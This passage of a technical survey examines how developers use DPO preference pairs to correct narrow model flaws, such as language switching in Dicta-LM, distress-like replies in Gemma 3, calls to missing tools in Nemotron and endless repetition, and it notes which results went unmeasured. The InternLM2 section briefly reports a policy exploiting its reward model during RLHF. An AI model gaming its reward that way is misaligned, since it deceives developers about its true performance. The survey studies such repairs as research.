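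As the model improved, Meta gave annotators more complex prompts in areas where it lagged. The new preference pairs therefore targeted weaknesses, but these were weaknesses in broad skills. Meta breaks down the comparisons by subject (82% general English, 7% coding, 5% other languages, 6% reasoning and tools), so the breakdown doesn't show how many addressed any one flaw. For some flaws of style, Meta instead used rules to change the training data. For example, to make the model less apologetic, the team found overused phrases such as "I'm sorry" and limited how often they appeared.

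DPO also introduced new flaws. Some models repeated themselves at the end of a response or stopped abruptly. Meta's team suspected that the cause was the formatting markers that appear in both responses of a pair, such as the one that ends a message. An end marker follows different text in each response, so it doesn't cancel out of the DPO loss as a shared opening does. Training makes the marker more likely after the preferred response and less likely after the rejected one. Meta left these markers out of the loss and added a small supervised fine-tuning term.

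Meta's team found that supervised fine-tuning on short conversations alone seriously weakened the model's handling of long documents. DPO on short conversations did not have this effect, as long as the fine-tuned model already handled long documents well. The team suspects this is because DPO took fewer training steps.

### A small repair in a Hebrew model

Shmidman, Shmidman and colleagues (2026) describe a much narrower correction in *Dicta-LM 3.0*. Their models work in Hebrew and English and can call tools such as web search. In testing, a model would switch to the language of a long search result, so a user who asked in Hebrew could get an answer in English.

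To build preference pairs, the researchers added an instruction after the search result, such as "Make sure your final response is in Hebrew", and sampled a reply. They deleted the instruction before storing the pair. The model could already answer in Hebrew when told to, so the instruction made good replies much more common. Suppose a model uses the right language 2% of the time on its own and 95% of the time with the instruction. A developer would need about 50 samples to get one good reply without the instruction, but usually only one with it. Because the stored pair leaves out the instruction, training on it teaches the model to use the right language without being told.

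The reply is also in the model's own style, so the model doesn't pick up another model's habits along with the correct behavior. The model wrote the reply for a slightly different prompt, so it isn't strictly on-policy. A developer who copies this method should remove replies that mention the instruction, because a reply that begins "As you asked, here is the answer in Hebrew" makes no sense once the instruction is deleted.

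The repair used some of a few thousand pairs, and the rest taught the model to call itself Dicta-LM rather than a name such as ChatGPT. For the ordinary chat models, these pairs were a small part of a 260,000-pair dataset. The reasoning models trained on the two small sets alone for 30 steps of 144 pairs each, which is at most 4,320 pairs. Shmidman and colleagues do not report how often the models switched languages before or after the repair. They also report no test of whether the models still answer in a different language when the user wants that, as when someone asks in Hebrew for an English email.

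The stored prompt should match what the model will see in use, so deleting the instruction is right only because users won't supply it. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) describes the opposite case, an agent that always receives an extra prompt in use. The first set of pairs left that prompt out, and training on them lowered the agent's average reward from 0.349 to 0.296. The next set kept the prompt and the results improved, although the researchers had also changed how they filtered the pairs.

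### The same method with measurements

In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) used nearly the same method and measured the result. They worked outside Google, which develops Gemma, so their paper describes an experiment on a released model and is not a developer's report. When users repeatedly rejected its answers, Gemma 3 27B often produced text that resembled distress, with apologies, self-criticism and sometimes incoherent outbursts. A language model rated the frustration expressed in each response from 0 to 10.

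The researchers added reassuring text to unsolvable number puzzles and to each rejection. Even then, 10.5% of replies scored 5 or more, so they kept only conversations that scored 0 or 1 throughout. They then removed the reassuring text and paired these calm replies with 280 replies that had scored at least 3 on the same puzzles.

One pass of DPO cut the share of responses scoring 5 or more from 35% to 0.3%. The improvement extended to factual questions and opinions, although all the training pairs were about number puzzles. Scores did not fall on tests of math, science, reasoning, resistance to common misconceptions or emotional understanding.

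Supervised fine-tuning on 650 calm replies, mixed with ordinary examples, did not reduce the flaw, but in the Qwen3 case involving user objections, fine-tuning on the chosen replies had worked better than DPO. One likely reason is that every rejected reply here showed the flaw, while many of Qwen3's rejected replies probably did not.

When Soligo and colleagues had the corrected model continue a partly written, extremely frustrated response, 38% of its continuations still scored 5 or more. The preference pairs contrasted calm replies with frustrated ones, but none showed a reply that began badly and recovered. The researchers tested the correction on only one model, and they argue that changing the original training would be better than repairing the model afterwards.

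### Tool calls and endless replies

The clearest measurements from a developer are in an appendix to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's report on a model that sometimes tried to call a tool, such as a Python interpreter, when it had none. The team sampled 32 solutions to each of 2,000 math and science problems and built about 50,000 pairs of three kinds:

- The prompt offered no tools, and the correct solution won.
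- The prompt offered tools, and the correct solution won.
- The prompt offered no tools, and a solution that tried to call one lost.

After 50 training steps, the results on two tests without tools were:

| Test | Calls to missing tools | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AIME25 (competition math) | 1.25% to 0% | 80.9% to 84.6% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 8.33% to 0.7% | 65.2% to 69.2% |

NVIDIA found that 10,000 pairs or fewer worked about as well. This is unsurprising, because 50 steps of 128 pairs use only 6,400 pairs. The accuracy gains may have little to do with the missing tools, since two of the three kinds of pairs rewarded correct answers directly. If the science test was the usual 198-question version of GPQA, the gain on it is only about eight questions.

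A model could stop calling missing tools by also calling available tools less often. The second kind of pair was presumably meant to prevent this, but the appendix has no results for prompts that do offer tools, so we can't tell whether it did. NVIDIA left DPO out of the released model because reinforcement learning had worked comparably well.

An earlier NVIDIA model used several rounds of DPO to improve its tool calls. A program labeled each sequence of calls by checking whether it had left a database in the right state. The model's report, *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025), tracks benchmark scores across the later training stages. A reinforcement-learning stage after DPO lowered scores on a broad knowledge test, and further training to imitate the original, larger model restored them. RLHF then improved chat but weakened other skills, which the team recovered by averaging the weights of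 two checkpoints. Cohere's *Command A* (2025) describes a similar final "polishing" phase, which alternates offline preference training with online reinforcement learning to avoid such losses. After repairs like these, it is hard to tell from the finished model's scores whether any one correction changed only the behavior it targeted.

Several developers have used preference pairs to discourage replies that repeat themselves endlessly. Mistral trained its small Ministral models with online DPO, in which a reward model ranked two newly sampled responses to each prompt. A simple rule made any looping response the loser, regardless of the reward model's ranking. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes online sampling as particularly important for this flaw, probably because a fixed dataset contains few of the model's own loops. The paper doesn't report how often the models looped before or after this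 training.

*Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (2025) describes constructing the rejected replies instead. Its developers wrote variations on each failing prompt and confirmed that the model repeated itself on those too. The chosen reply was the correct answer, and the rejected replies contained 2, 4, 8 or 16 repetitions. Because the developers checked that each new prompt triggered the flaw, these pairs are less likely to fail as the invented ones did in the counseling study.

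### Missing comparisons

These accounts differ widely in what they measured:

| Model | Flaw | New pairs | Change in the flaw | Published check of the nearest related behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | Harmful responses | Not given | Down 75%, all safety training combined | Harmless refusals, final models only |
| Dicta-LM 3.0 | Switching language | Part of a few thousand | Not given | None |
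| Ministral 3 | Endless replies | Not given | Not given | None |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | Calling missing tools | About 50,000 of three kinds | 8.33% to 0.7% on GPQA | None with tools available |
| Gemma 3 (outside researchers) | Distress-like replies | 280 | 35% to 0.3% | Emotional understanding |

None of the developers' accounts compares the corrected model with one given the same further training without the new pairs. When a round contains dozens of fixes, there is also no way to tell which of them worked, or whether one fix caused a problem that another hid. Even NVIDIA's before-and-after figures combine the effects of three kinds of preference pair.

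Developers also tend to describe only the version they kept, but the study of tool-calling agents describes failed ones too. Its researchers tried 16 combinations of β, learning rate and number of steps. One improved the agent on airline, retail and banking tasks. Another reduced the banking score to 0.01, and a third caused severe forgetting on the airline and retail tasks. The most useful warning sign was a negative implicit reward for the chosen response. This is a form of likelihood displacement, and a wide gap between the rewards for the chosen and rejected responses can hide it.

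Developers could also look for side effects by comparing the model before and after a round. *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) describes a similar comparison for a model trained with RLHF. The developers compared responses from early and late in each round to find new ways in which the policy was exploiting the reward model. Over three rounds, they built thousands of preference pairs against those patterns and used them to patch the reward model. In a model trained with DPO, the same comparison can reveal flaws that nobody thought to test for.

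Some of the missing evidence would have taken little work to collect. Dicta-LM's developers could have checked whether the repair worked by counting language switches in a few hundred conversations with each version of their reasoning models, before and after the 30 steps of DPO.
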